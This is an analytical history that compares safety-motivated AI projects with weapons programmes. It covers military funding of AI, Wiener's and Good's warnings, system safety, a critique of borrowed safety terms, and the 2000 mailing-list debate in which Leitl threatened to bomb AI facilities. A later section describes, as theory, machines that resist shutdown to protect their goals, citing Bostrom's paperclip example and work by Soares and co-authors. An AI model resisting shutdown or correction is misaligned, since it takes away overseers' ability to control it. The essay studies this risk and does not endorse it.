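# AI safety and the comparison with weapons programmes: military origins, strategic advantage and the arguments for and against

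## What it means to say that an AI safety project resembles a weapons programme

Some groups set out to build advanced artificial intelligence because they believe they will do it more safely than anyone else. Critics, rivals, officials and sometimes their own founders have compared such groups to weapons programmes. In September 2000 Eugene Leitl, a participant in an online debate about future technology, wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded a nonprofit that summer to build a benevolent AI, objected in *Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), asking whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people running the facilities.

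People who say an AI safety project resembles a weapons programme may mean that its ideas, money or people came from military work (origin), that it operates with secrecy and guarded sites (form), that its builders want the product to give power over others (purpose), or that rivals will respond to it as they would to a weapon (reaction). Debaters often confuse these meanings, for instance by treating a military grant in a field's past as evidence that the field now plans for domination.

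### Basic terms

In a safety-motivated AI project, people try to build advanced AI and give safety as their reason. They expect someone to build it anyway and trust themselves to be more careful. Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), is an early example. According to the Foresight Institute's notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the nonprofit's long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program that could improve itself, which would become the first AI beyond the human level. After replying to Leitl, Yudkowsky (2000) added in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that all he could do about the situation was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

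Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances past human intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the example of a Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, that would gladly work on defences but refuse to work on weapons. He ruled out any design that depended on keeping the AI weak or misinformed, because he expected such restraints to fail in the long run.

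Alignment, now the more common term, has a wider meaning. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. In one of its examples, a system asked by its makers for a cure for cancer turns to forced experiments on people, which makes it badly misaligned with its makers. By the same definition, a targeting system that did exactly what a general wanted would be aligned with the general, so success at alignment does not determine whether a project's product is a weapon.

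A strategic technology is one whose possession changes the balance of power between states or organisations, so that they guard it and compete for it. The atomic bomb is the plainest example. An arms race followed it, and the effects of that race on the political order are still evident, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and harmful ends. In the debate of 2000, Leitl gave the example of recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different sources that can help make both medicines and biological weapons. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, accepted the example and replied that the inventors bear responsibility for both uses. He thought they go ahead because the good has almost always outweighed the bad. Nuclear weapons have few or no civilian uses, as Yudkowsky remarked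 the next year, but a general-purpose AI would have many. An outsider therefore learns little about a project's purpose from the fact that it is building such an AI.

In international relations, a security dilemma exists when many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, according to the political scientist Robert Jervis's definition, quoted in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. For example, a country that fears invasion moves tanks to its border. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the country is frightened or aggressive, so it moves up tanks of its own, and two states that wanted only security end up closer to war. An AI project that keeps its research secret so that careless people cannot use it may have the same effect on the projects it shuts out.

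### The four claims

The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 probably killed more than 100,000 people, according to Scientific American. The project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*.

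Historians can establish whether a project has military origins from budgets, personnel files and correspondence. A project can have such origins without resembling a weapons programme in any other way. Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, grew out of the work of Enrico Fermi's team, which achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction for the Manhattan Project. Its 1946 charter was to continue research into nuclear energy. A laboratory with these origins can publish its results and work on power stations without alarming anyone.

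A project resembles a weapons programme in form when people organise it with secrecy, guarded sites, urgency and central direction. The Manhattan Project had all of these. Private firms built and managed "secret cities" for its workers, and one of them, Oak Ridge, had grown to about 75,000 people by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* But a drug company hurrying to finish a vaccine before an epidemic spreads may also keep its data secret, post guards, work to a deadline and answer to a single director, without owing anything to the military, seeking power over anyone or starting an arms race.

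To establish a project's purpose, an investigator has to examine the builders' plans, their customers and the design itself for evidence of what the product is meant to do. Funding and security are a poor guide to purpose. A few programmers with no military connections could publish all their code, work from spare bedrooms and still intend to build a machine that governs everyone else. If nobody took them seriously, their work would provoke no reaction either.

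How others react to a project depends on what they believe about it, and they may be wrong. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 1 October 2000, Leitl wrote that a mistake on his part would kill some AI researchers, while a mistake on theirs might kill everybody. He did not accuse them of wanting to conquer anyone, so by his reasoning even an open laboratory with civilian origins and harmless aims could become a target. Leitl was one man in an argument and had no weapons, but a government that has them could reason the same way.

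The claims are logically independent, but in practice one can become true because another is. Rivals who cannot see inside a project have to guess its purpose, and cautious rivals assume the worst, so secrecy can provoke a hostile reaction to a project that threatens no one. Builders who then expect sabotage hire guards and tell outsiders even less. Eventually they may decide that they need power over their rivals to be safe, which changes the project's purpose as well.

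### Three projects scored

The table applies the four claims to three cases: the Manhattan Project; an imagined public-health laboratory that keeps dangerous viruses to develop vaccines; and the Singularity Institute in 2000 and 2001, when it was a small nonprofit planning to build the first superhuman AI.

| Claim | Manhattan Project | Public-health virus laboratory | Singularity Institute, 2000–2001 |
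|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Partly: military direction and government money, but ideas from university physics | No: a health ministry founded it to fight disease | No: a private founder who looked to private donors |
| Form | Yes: secret sites, wartime urgency, central command | Partly: guards and locked doors, but open publication and no race | Partly: a closed team and a deadline, but no guarded site and a published theory |
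| Purpose | Yes: a weapon to use against an enemy | No: vaccines | Disputed: a machine with vast power, which its designers wanted to protect everyone |
| Reaction | Yes: an arms race followed | Sometimes: other states may suspect hidden weapons work | Barely: a hypothetical threat, and opposition that the founder expected later |

The Manhattan Project, the standard example of a weapons programme, began in large part in civilian science. Its managers turned existing scientific discoveries into a new kind of weapon, and Fermi's team worked at the University of Chicago. If military origins were the test of a weapons programme, the Manhattan Project would only partly meet it.

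An AI project can have security like that of a weapons programme without sharing its purpose. A virus laboratory has guards to stop theft and airlocks to contain viruses, and it would be wrong to infer from either that the laboratory makes weapons. Secrecy at an AI project may have an equally innocent explanation or a bad one, and the two look the same to outsiders.

In form, the Singularity Institute resembled a weapons programme in some ways but not in others. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, which he thought the invention most likely to wipe out humanity. He originally planned an open-source effort with an industry around it. In case a government banned AI research, he suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries and warned that the project might have to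 "go underground". After the institute was founded in July 2000, he marked much of the plan as obsolete, and a private research team replaced the open-source effort. The deadline, the precautions against a ban and the private team somewhat resemble a weapons programme. However, he expected to begin with one or two full-time developers, and the institute published its theory of Friendly AI and urged other AI projects to adopt it, which competitors in an arms race would be unlikely to do. He made an exception to this openness for emergencies. Because he feared a public panic, he wrote that a project that found its AI improving itself at runaway speed should call the institute's specialist, who should tell no one else, not even Yudkowsky.

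Purpose is harder to compare. Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI beyond the human level to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He denied that this amounted to domination, arguing that an AI could have physical power without using it to rule. People tend to abuse power because evolution gave them that tendency, he argued, and a designed mind need not share it. In the outcome he thought likely, which he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence would act as a kind of operating system for all the matter within human reach. It would make it impossible to kill or injure anyone without that person's permission, and would otherwise leave people free. The programmers would not command it, and the AI itself would work out from its values and the facts whether to take this form.

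The Singularity Institute's founder did not seek to rule, and in that respect his machine was unlike a bomb, which its owner controls. But everyone else would live under a power that they had never chosen and that a small private team had designed. A foreign government would also have no way to check in advance that the machine would be as impartial as its designers hoped. This counts as "power over others" if the phrase covers any power that other people cannot refuse, but not if it means only power in the builders' hands. A rival state is likely to care about the wider meaning.

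The project had provoked little reaction by 2001. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky noted that no group yet directly opposed the project's immediate aims. He expected that to change, and prepared for regulation, public hostility and even opponents who broke the law.

### What military descent proves

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging what something is now by where it came from. A critic commits it by arguing that an AI project serves a military end because armed forces paid for early computing research and the project depends on computing. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because people can put an inherited technique, building or organisation to a new use.

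A laboratory's origin in a weapons programme does not show whether it makes weapons today. The Department of Energy says that the American national laboratories would not exist in their present form without the Manhattan Project, and that the project became the organisational model for American "big science" in the second half of the twentieth century. Argonne and Los Alamos both descend from the project, but Argonne was chartered for energy research, while Los Alamos, where the project designed its bombs, still designs nuclear weapons.

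Purposes can also change within a single organisation. The Singularity Institute began with the aim of building advanced AI and later shifted to the safety problems that such an AI would pose, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. This should trouble defenders of safety-motivated projects as much as critics. Anyone who argues that a project cannot be a weapons programme because its founders cared about safety is also judging it by its origins, and so commits the same fallacy.

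Military ancestry can still be evidence that a project has a military purpose. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common such ancestry is among projects with a military purpose than among the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI project in ten has a military purpose, and that investigators would find military ancestry in 95 per cent of those and in 90 per cent of the others. Finding it in a project then raises the probability of a military purpose only from 10 per cent to about 10.5, because almost all projects in the field have such ancestry. Now suppose that a defence ministry funds and sets the requirements for 80 per cent of the projects with a military purpose and 10 per cent of the others. Learning that about a project raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 47.

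A project's military origins therefore matter most where part of the old relationship continues. The original funder may still pay for the work and choose the problems. Staff may move back and forth between the project and a weapons laboratory, or a contract may give the armed forces first use of the results. The engineers may still measure success by a standard that only a soldier would need. In each case, most of the evidence for the resemblance comes from present facts, and the history mainly helps an investigator decide where to look.

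A project's military origins are weak evidence of its purpose, but a rival's intelligence service that can see little else about the project may treat them as a warning and advise its government to arm.

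## Military sources of AI research and of safety engineering, 1940 to 2000

Some of the scientists who first warned about intelligent machines had done military research in the Second World War. The Department of Defense later paid for most of the US government's AI research. Engineers who had worked on nuclear weapons and missiles developed ways to judge whether a dangerous machine was safe enough to use. A critic who says that AI safety has military origins may mean the people, the money or the methods. Evidence about one of these proves little about the others, because scientists can take their ideas with them when they leave weapons work, and a defence agency can pay for research without supplying any ideas.

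### Norbert Wiener

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. He spent much of the next few years on an "anti-aircraft predictor", as Najafi and Galison recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003). A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so a gunner has to aim where the bomber will be. Wiener's device was meant to calculate that position. Its success depended partly on what kind of enemy pilot Wiener imagined.

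In an earlier article also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, the historian Peter Galison (1994) wrote that Wiener came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and then of the feedback by which the human body controls its movements. The weapons project gave Wiener a job and also one of his main ideas, the science that he called cybernetics after the war.

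Wiener soon turned against weapons research. When a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked for a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war, he refused in a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a scientist could no longer assume that giving out information was innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted with it. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

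Wiener admitted that his refusal would have little practical effect, because the government owned the paper and the company could ask the government for it. He was protesting only "pro forma", to raise the moral question. He did not favour military secrecy either. He thought that if the wartime limits on discussion between scientists continued in peacetime, they would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He wanted a say in who received his own work. In the letter he warns about the people who will own a technology and does not mention machines that escape control.

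Wiener gave his warning about machines in a lecture in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His main evidence was an IBM program that played checkers and learned from its record of past games, changing the weight it gave to such things as the number of pieces it had won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener argued that people might eventually understand such a machine, but that the understanding could come too late to be of use, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it.

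He therefore warned that if people use a machine that acts too quickly and irrevocably for them to step in before it has finished, they had better check beforehand that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire", rather than something that only looks like it. In his civilian example, the managers of a bottle factory program it for maximum productivity, and the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his military example, a learning machine decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

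The machines in these examples do what their instructions specify, and the harm comes from something the instructions left out, not from hatred or a desire for power. Wiener expected control to become harder as machines improved. He compared the problem to that of a slave owner, who wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, although a slave cannot be completely both.

### I. J. Good

I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the war, wrote the argument that later authors on runaway AI quote most often. In the early 1960s he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence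 far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's warning is in the proviso, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with a recommendation: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted people to build the machine soon, and he relied on the machine itself to provide the method of controlling it. Wiener, by contrast, ended his lecture by doubting that people are always better off rushing to use new powers.

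flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, points out that Good's paper thanks a typist at "IDA". The initials probably stand for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Department of Defense. If so, a defence institute helped to produce one of the founding texts on runaway AI. But the paper's argument has no military premise. Its weak step is perhaps the assumption that a machine good at everything people do would also be good at designing its own successor quickly.

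### Who paid for AI research

The 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop on machine intelligence, the best-known founding event of AI, had civilian funding. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed it in 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and companies were to pay their own researchers. Private philanthropy and industry also supported much of the research that led up to the workshop.

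Some of the participants nevertheless had military backing or experience. Shannon had worked on control systems for weapons during the war. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to report on their work, which that summer produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for almost all of their work through RAND, the research institute it had established after the war. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a military-funded laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

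AI research was still small when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office in 1962. From then until the 1990s, the agency provided most of the country's support for AI. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who created the office, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to advanced military command systems, but researchers had great freedom for the first ten to fifteen years. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

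Congress ended some of this freedom in 1969. The Vietnam War had made many Americans uneasy about the military's influence over university science, and Congress responded with the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. DARPA kept funding AI, but its managers now had to justify each programme by its military value, which pushed AI research closer to military applications.

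Some military research later found civilian uses. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to developing computers that could understand continuous speech. The agency's managers disagreed about whether the results met the goals, and they ended the programme without the planned second phase. Two graduate students who had worked on it at Carnegie Mellon University, James and Janet Baker, later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA also supplied American forces in Bosnia with devices that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian.

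DARPA ran the Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993. Its planners wanted to advance computer chips, machine design and AI software together until they had machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. To interest the armed services, they promised the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. President Reagan's defence build-up made the money available, and Congress was worried about Japan, whose government had announced its own AI programme, the Fifth Generation.

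The National Research Council's figures for the middle of the programme show how much of the government's AI research came from the defence budget.

| Federal spending on AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $105.6 million | $274 million |
| Total without Strategic Computing | $56.6 million | $159 million |
| Defense Department's share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Defense Department's share of applied research | 92% | 95% |

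Taking basic and applied research together, the Defense Department paid for about 84 per cent of the total in both years.

DARPA commissioned the historians Roland and Shiman to write *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the programme. They argued with the agency over who would control the findings, and Roland finished the book independently after the agency's money ran out. Roland and Shiman put the programme's cost at $1,000,417,775.68. By their account, DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. The Army did not get its vehicle, and the Air Force did not get its pilot's assistant. The managers kept the parts that worked, above all computers with many processors running in parallel, and renamed the effort "high performance computing".

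Some of the smaller projects did reach the armed forces. In 1990 the Army used a planning program called DART to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Another project was close to the use of computers that had worried Wiener. Its designers wanted to cut the time needed to revise the American nuclear war plan from eighteen months to three days, and the time needed to retarget strategic weapons from eight hours to three minutes, so that commanders could change targets during an enemy attack. Wiener had imagined a learning machine that would make the decision itself. This project was a tool for planners, but it would have left people much less time to notice a mistake.

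Defence money largely funded the growth of AI as a technical field, but this history is much weaker evidence that AI safety had military origins. Strategic Computing's four official goals were better machine intelligence, the transfer of university research to the defence industry, more trained scientists, and shared equipment for research. None of them concerned the gap between the purpose people give a machine and the purpose they really want. The Singularity Institute, which took up that problem in 2000, sought funding from private donors.

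### Risk analysis, system safety and red-teaming

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear and electrical engineer, worked on the Manhattan Project, where he helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. He then worked on nuclear power generation at Atomics International and became a pioneer of quantitative risk analysis. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute start from his work. They explain that engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people a failure will kill, but cannot calculate how much of that risk is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or person will accept, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk.

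For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He proposed a design target of one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the minimal risk everyone faces from natural hazards. Starr had come from the bomb project, but he proposed these figures for power stations, so the term "military origins" fits his career better than his thresholds.

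System safety, the discipline of finding and controlling hazards across a whole system, grew out of the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Each missile involved explosive fuels, electronics, a warhead and a human crew, and a combination of events could cause an accident even if every part worked as intended. In the early 1960s engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst begins with an accident, such as an unintended launch, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The Defense Department turned the wider approach into a general standard, MIL-STD-882, under which engineers are to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest.

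Red-teaming took its name from Cold War exercises in which a "red" team of Americans played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists adopted the term for staged attacks that test whether an organisation's staff can detect an intruder and respond.

The following example shows how a system safety analysis works. The silo and all its numbers are invented.

1. Engineers identify a hazard: fuel may leak inside an occupied missile silo and catch fire.
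2. They judge its severity. An explosion would kill the crew, so they place it in the gravest category.
3. They estimate its probability. They expect one leak per silo every 50 years and expect one leak in ten to ignite, so an unprotected silo would explode once in 500 years on average.
4. They compare this with the acceptable threshold. The responsible authority has decided to accept no more than one explosion per silo in 100,000 years, so they must make an explosion 200 times less likely.
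5. They add a ventilation system that clears the fuel before it can ignite. To meet the threshold, it may fail in no more than one leak in 200.
6. They test it and find that it fails about three times in 1,000. An explosion should now occur once in about 167,000 years, which is within the threshold.

Engineers sort protective systems into safety integrity levels by how often they fail when needed. The ventilation system would fall in level 2, which covers failure rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Level 4, the strictest, covers rates from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Even after a system meets its threshold, engineers should keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

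The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A regulator can challenge any step. For example, if the estimate that one leak in ten ignites was based on a different fuel, the regulator can reject the whole case. The regulator may also object to the threshold. With 100 such silos, the country should expect an explosion about every 1,700 years, and the public may find that too often.

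### The dispute over borrowed words

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which they describe as taking over the vocabulary of safety engineering and removing its meaning. They argue that the leaders of these groups compare the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons and warn of a race with China, but have dropped the risk thresholds that engineers worked out during the nuclear arms race, the one part of the nuclear example that protected people. Khlaaf and West also reject the nuclear comparison itself because, in their view, AI is not a weapon. It supports or automates human decisions, and its military value is hard to demonstrate.

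Khlaaf and West use "safety case" as a main example. A public decision about tolerable risk should first set the threshold, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, instead bases a "robustness target" on a safety case. In the silo example, this would let the engineers choose the threshold while writing the argument that they had met it. Khlaaf and West also criticise companies that promise to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". The companies do not say what counts as a catastrophe or how small its probability must be, so no test could show that they had failed.

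The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In AI it usually means testers probe a model for harmful answers and developers then adjust its safeguards. Khlaaf and West say the nearest established technique is stress-testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to find unknown ways it can fail. But a stress test is tied to a set of requirements for a particular job. An officer can't tell from a list of a general-purpose model's harmful answers whether the model can safely help choose targets.

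Khlaaf and West's political objection is that AI companies are in effect deciding how many deaths are acceptable and justifying the decision by national advantage. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and he saw experts acting as decision-makers as a sign of autocracy. He also distinguished between the total harm and how it is distributed. One person disabled for a year loses as many days in total as 365 people disabled for a day each, but a society that values individuals will regard the one person's loss as worse. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations put too much weight on the total and on their own survival. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies that appeal to a race with China make the same mistake.

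Khlaaf and West expect the new meanings to mislead military officials, who may approve a weak system because its paperwork has a familiar name. They also think the change has made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, including building reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West point out that the purpose of safety engineering was to make such plants reliable.

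People who write safety cases for AI could defend the looser usage. A missile silo has one purpose and a fixed design, and its engineers can test a valve a thousand times. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different aims, and no one has a record of how often such models cause catastrophes. A precise figure for that risk would be a guess, but readers could mistake it for a measurement. Wiener noted the same difficulty with nuclear war, since no one could collect enough experience of it to train a machine. A company may therefore do better to publish an argument that outsiders can criticise than to wait for figures that no one can supply.

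Khlaaf and West offer a partial answer by comparing AI with aviation. American regulators certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. A company that cannot state where its model will operate, or how often it may fail there, can keep it away from work on which lives depend. This argument is strong for military systems with a defined task, such as picking targets from intercepted phone calls, because the standards already exist and the armed forces can apply them. It is weaker against research on whether a future model might deceive its makers, because a company has to decide whether to train the model before anyone has settled its use.

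Khlaaf and West complain that alignment research is about what a system intends rather than about hazards. Yet they define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a harmful way, "including due to the system intent itself". Wiener's bottle factory fits that definition, because every machine in it works properly and the harm comes from the goal. Alignment researchers can reasonably claim to be studying a type of hazard, even if they have not learned to measure it as engineers would. Khlaaf and West accept that engineers can usefully apply systematic safety thinking to tests of a model's capabilities, and Khlaaf co-wrote a hazard analysis for code-writing language models in 2022.

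### How much AI safety inherited

Burden and colleagues trace the field through thinkers rather than funders. Their history of the twentieth century includes Turing, Good and John von Neumann, the mathematician who first spoke of a technological "singularity", after which progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. The writer Vernor Vinge made the term popular in a 1993 essay that drew heavily on Good and warned of human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected people to remain in control and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees was unconvinced and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

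By the same account, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the subject more rigorous after 2000. They described an AI as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected value, and asked what such an agent would do with a badly chosen goal. Much of this discussion took place in online communities and in new research centres, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005.

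Some of the thinkers in this history had military connections. Turing and Good were wartime codebreakers, and von Neumann was a consultant to RAND. The mathematics had military connections too. Von Neumann helped found game theory, and the Air Force and the Navy paid for much of Newell and Simon's early work on decision-making. But armed forces employed a large share of that generation's mathematicians, so a history of weather forecasting or economics would also include many people with military connections.

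Bostrom's best-known example closely resembles one of Wiener's. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. Wiener had used a bottle factory to make the same point about a badly chosen goal more than forty years earlier. Bostrom may have taken the idea from Wiener, but both could have found it in old stories about wishes that come true too literally, several of which Wiener retold in his lecture.

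Wiener's owner fails to stop the factory because he does not learn in time that he should. But Bostrom's machine would itself prevent people from switching it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Nate Soares and his co-authors later found that a machine with a shutdown button will resist being shut down if it values shutdown too little, and will try to make people press the button if it values shutdown too much. An indifferent machine will take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. In Burden and colleagues' history, the idea that a machine would resist correction for the sake of its goal came from civilian researchers and philosophers, long after the wartime generation.

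Khlaaf and West would add that the field did not grow out of safety engineering either. If they are right that AI researchers borrowed the terms "safety case" and "red-teaming" and changed their meanings, the military-sounding vocabulary is poor evidence that the field has military origins.

The armed forces contributed less to AI safety than to AI research. Defence money funded much of the technical field that all AI projects now use. Wiener also developed cybernetics from ideas about feedback that came from his war work. But neither his warning about the purposes given to machines nor Good's argument about machine self-improvement depends on a military premise, and neither man was trying to design a weapon when he made them. Safety-minded companies that later took on defence customers chose to do so.

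## The first arguments about Friendly AI as a military project, 2000 to 2009

Between 2000 and 2009 a small group of people, mostly on mailing lists, argued about whether a project to build Friendly AI was like a weapons programme, and whether it could safely become part of one. Nobody had built the kind of machine they were discussing, so they had to argue from assumptions about how it would work. Many of their disagreements arose because those assumptions differed.

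### Bill Joy on weapons and commercial technologies

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems (Joy, 2000). He wrote that governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their own laboratories, largely for military use, while companies were developing genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. Building a nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought that individuals or small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He also feared that the products of these technologies, unlike bombs, would copy themselves.

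If Joy was right, a technology can be as dangerous as a weapon even if it has no military origins, secret sites or hostile purpose. Governments would also find it harder to control than nuclear weapons, because they would have no uranium to track and no large factories to inspect.

Joy took a different lesson from the Manhattan Project. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for building the bomb, and some physicists thought perhaps the work should stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists, argued for continuing so that the United Nations, then about to be founded, would know that atomic weapons existed. Joy found this reason strange and thought momentum was a more likely explanation, since the first test was close. The scientists went ahead even though, by Joy's account, a calculation had put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. A team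 that builds advanced AI because someone worse might do it first could likewise continue after that rival drops out.

### The Extropians exchange

The Extropians were an online group of libertarians who wanted to use technology to go beyond human limits. *a double feature on the extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson among the prominent members. On 25 September 2000 one member wrote on their mailing list that the public did not need to fund AI because the American military was already spending millions on it. Franklin Wayne Poley replied that this "could be a nightmare". He wrote that if armed forces were in an AI race, they might soon have machines working on military science 24 hours a day. Samantha Atkins, another member, thought it unlikely that machines would overtake people within a decade.

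Four days later Eugene Leitl made his remark about nuking facilities. He did not object to military machines as such, and in August he had written that advanced weapons would have to take people out of the control loop because people react too slowly. He was afraid of an AI that improved itself beyond anyone's control, especially one that its makers had evolved by trial and error rather than designed. He compared himself to the Peacers in Vernor Vinge's fiction, who suppress dangerous technology by force. But he said he disliked where the logic was leading and that there must be a more constructive way out.

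Yudkowsky replied that one group would create one mind, which would create the Singularity. He thought the dynamics of technology and intelligence had settled this, so it was not a policy decision and nobody could change it. He thought voting and laws made sense when people had to deal with each other repeatedly, but that for a single engineering decision it was best to trust the engineer who made it. Politics and force, in his view, would only lower the chance of a good outcome. He added that he would trust any successful AI team that showed a basic concern for Friendliness, not only his own. Within the hour he corrected himself, saying that good intentions were not enough without competence and that he was not enthusiastic about relying on the competence of whoever came first.

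Robin Hanson pointed out that it was inconsistent for Yudkowsky to trust scientists when, a week earlier, he had doubted that the "Earthweb", an imagined network through which the public would make decisions partly by betting, would always be benevolent. Hanson accused him of wanting to impose on people a choice that they would not make for themselves. Yudkowsky answered that he was not claiming scientists were much better than the public, since he expected good intentions from perhaps 80 per cent of AI scientists and 70 per cent of people in the street. He was relying on there being only one decision, and wrote that "we'd be doomed" if the world had to trust a thousand teams to build a thousand AIs.

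Much depends on that premise. By Yudkowsky's own figure, if one team builds the only AI that matters, the chance that it means well is 80 per cent. If ten independent teams each build one, and a single ill-intentioned team is enough for disaster, the chance that all ten mean well is about 11 per cent. Even if Yudkowsky was right that there would be only one mind, politics could still play a part, because governments could influence which group built it, what the group had to prove beforehand, and whether anyone outside could stop it.

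### Leitl's arithmetic

Leitl defended his threat by weighing some dead researchers against everyone on Earth, and perhaps the inhabitants of other planets. If only expected deaths count, a strike that would kill 1,000 people to protect six billion, Leitl's figure for the Earth, is justified whenever the facility has more than about a one in six million chance of killing everyone. By that standard, somebody should have bombed the site of the first atomic test, given the risk that Joy reported. Leitl did require that the threat be convincing, a stricter condition that doesn't follow from his arithmetic, and he wanted second, third and fourth opinions before anyone acted.

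The calculation also leaves out the harm of destroying a Friendly AI project by mistake. Yudkowsky replied that if Leitl was wrong, everyone might die from grey goo, his term for runaway nanotechnology, because the Friendly AI that could have prevented it would be gone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, that a successful AI would remove all danger from nanotechnology, and that without one the danger is 20 per cent. A strike then doubles the risk of extinction. If the AI risk is instead 20 per cent and the nanotechnology risk 10 per cent, a strike halves it. The number of researchers killed hardly affects either result, which depends on two probabilities that neither man could measure.

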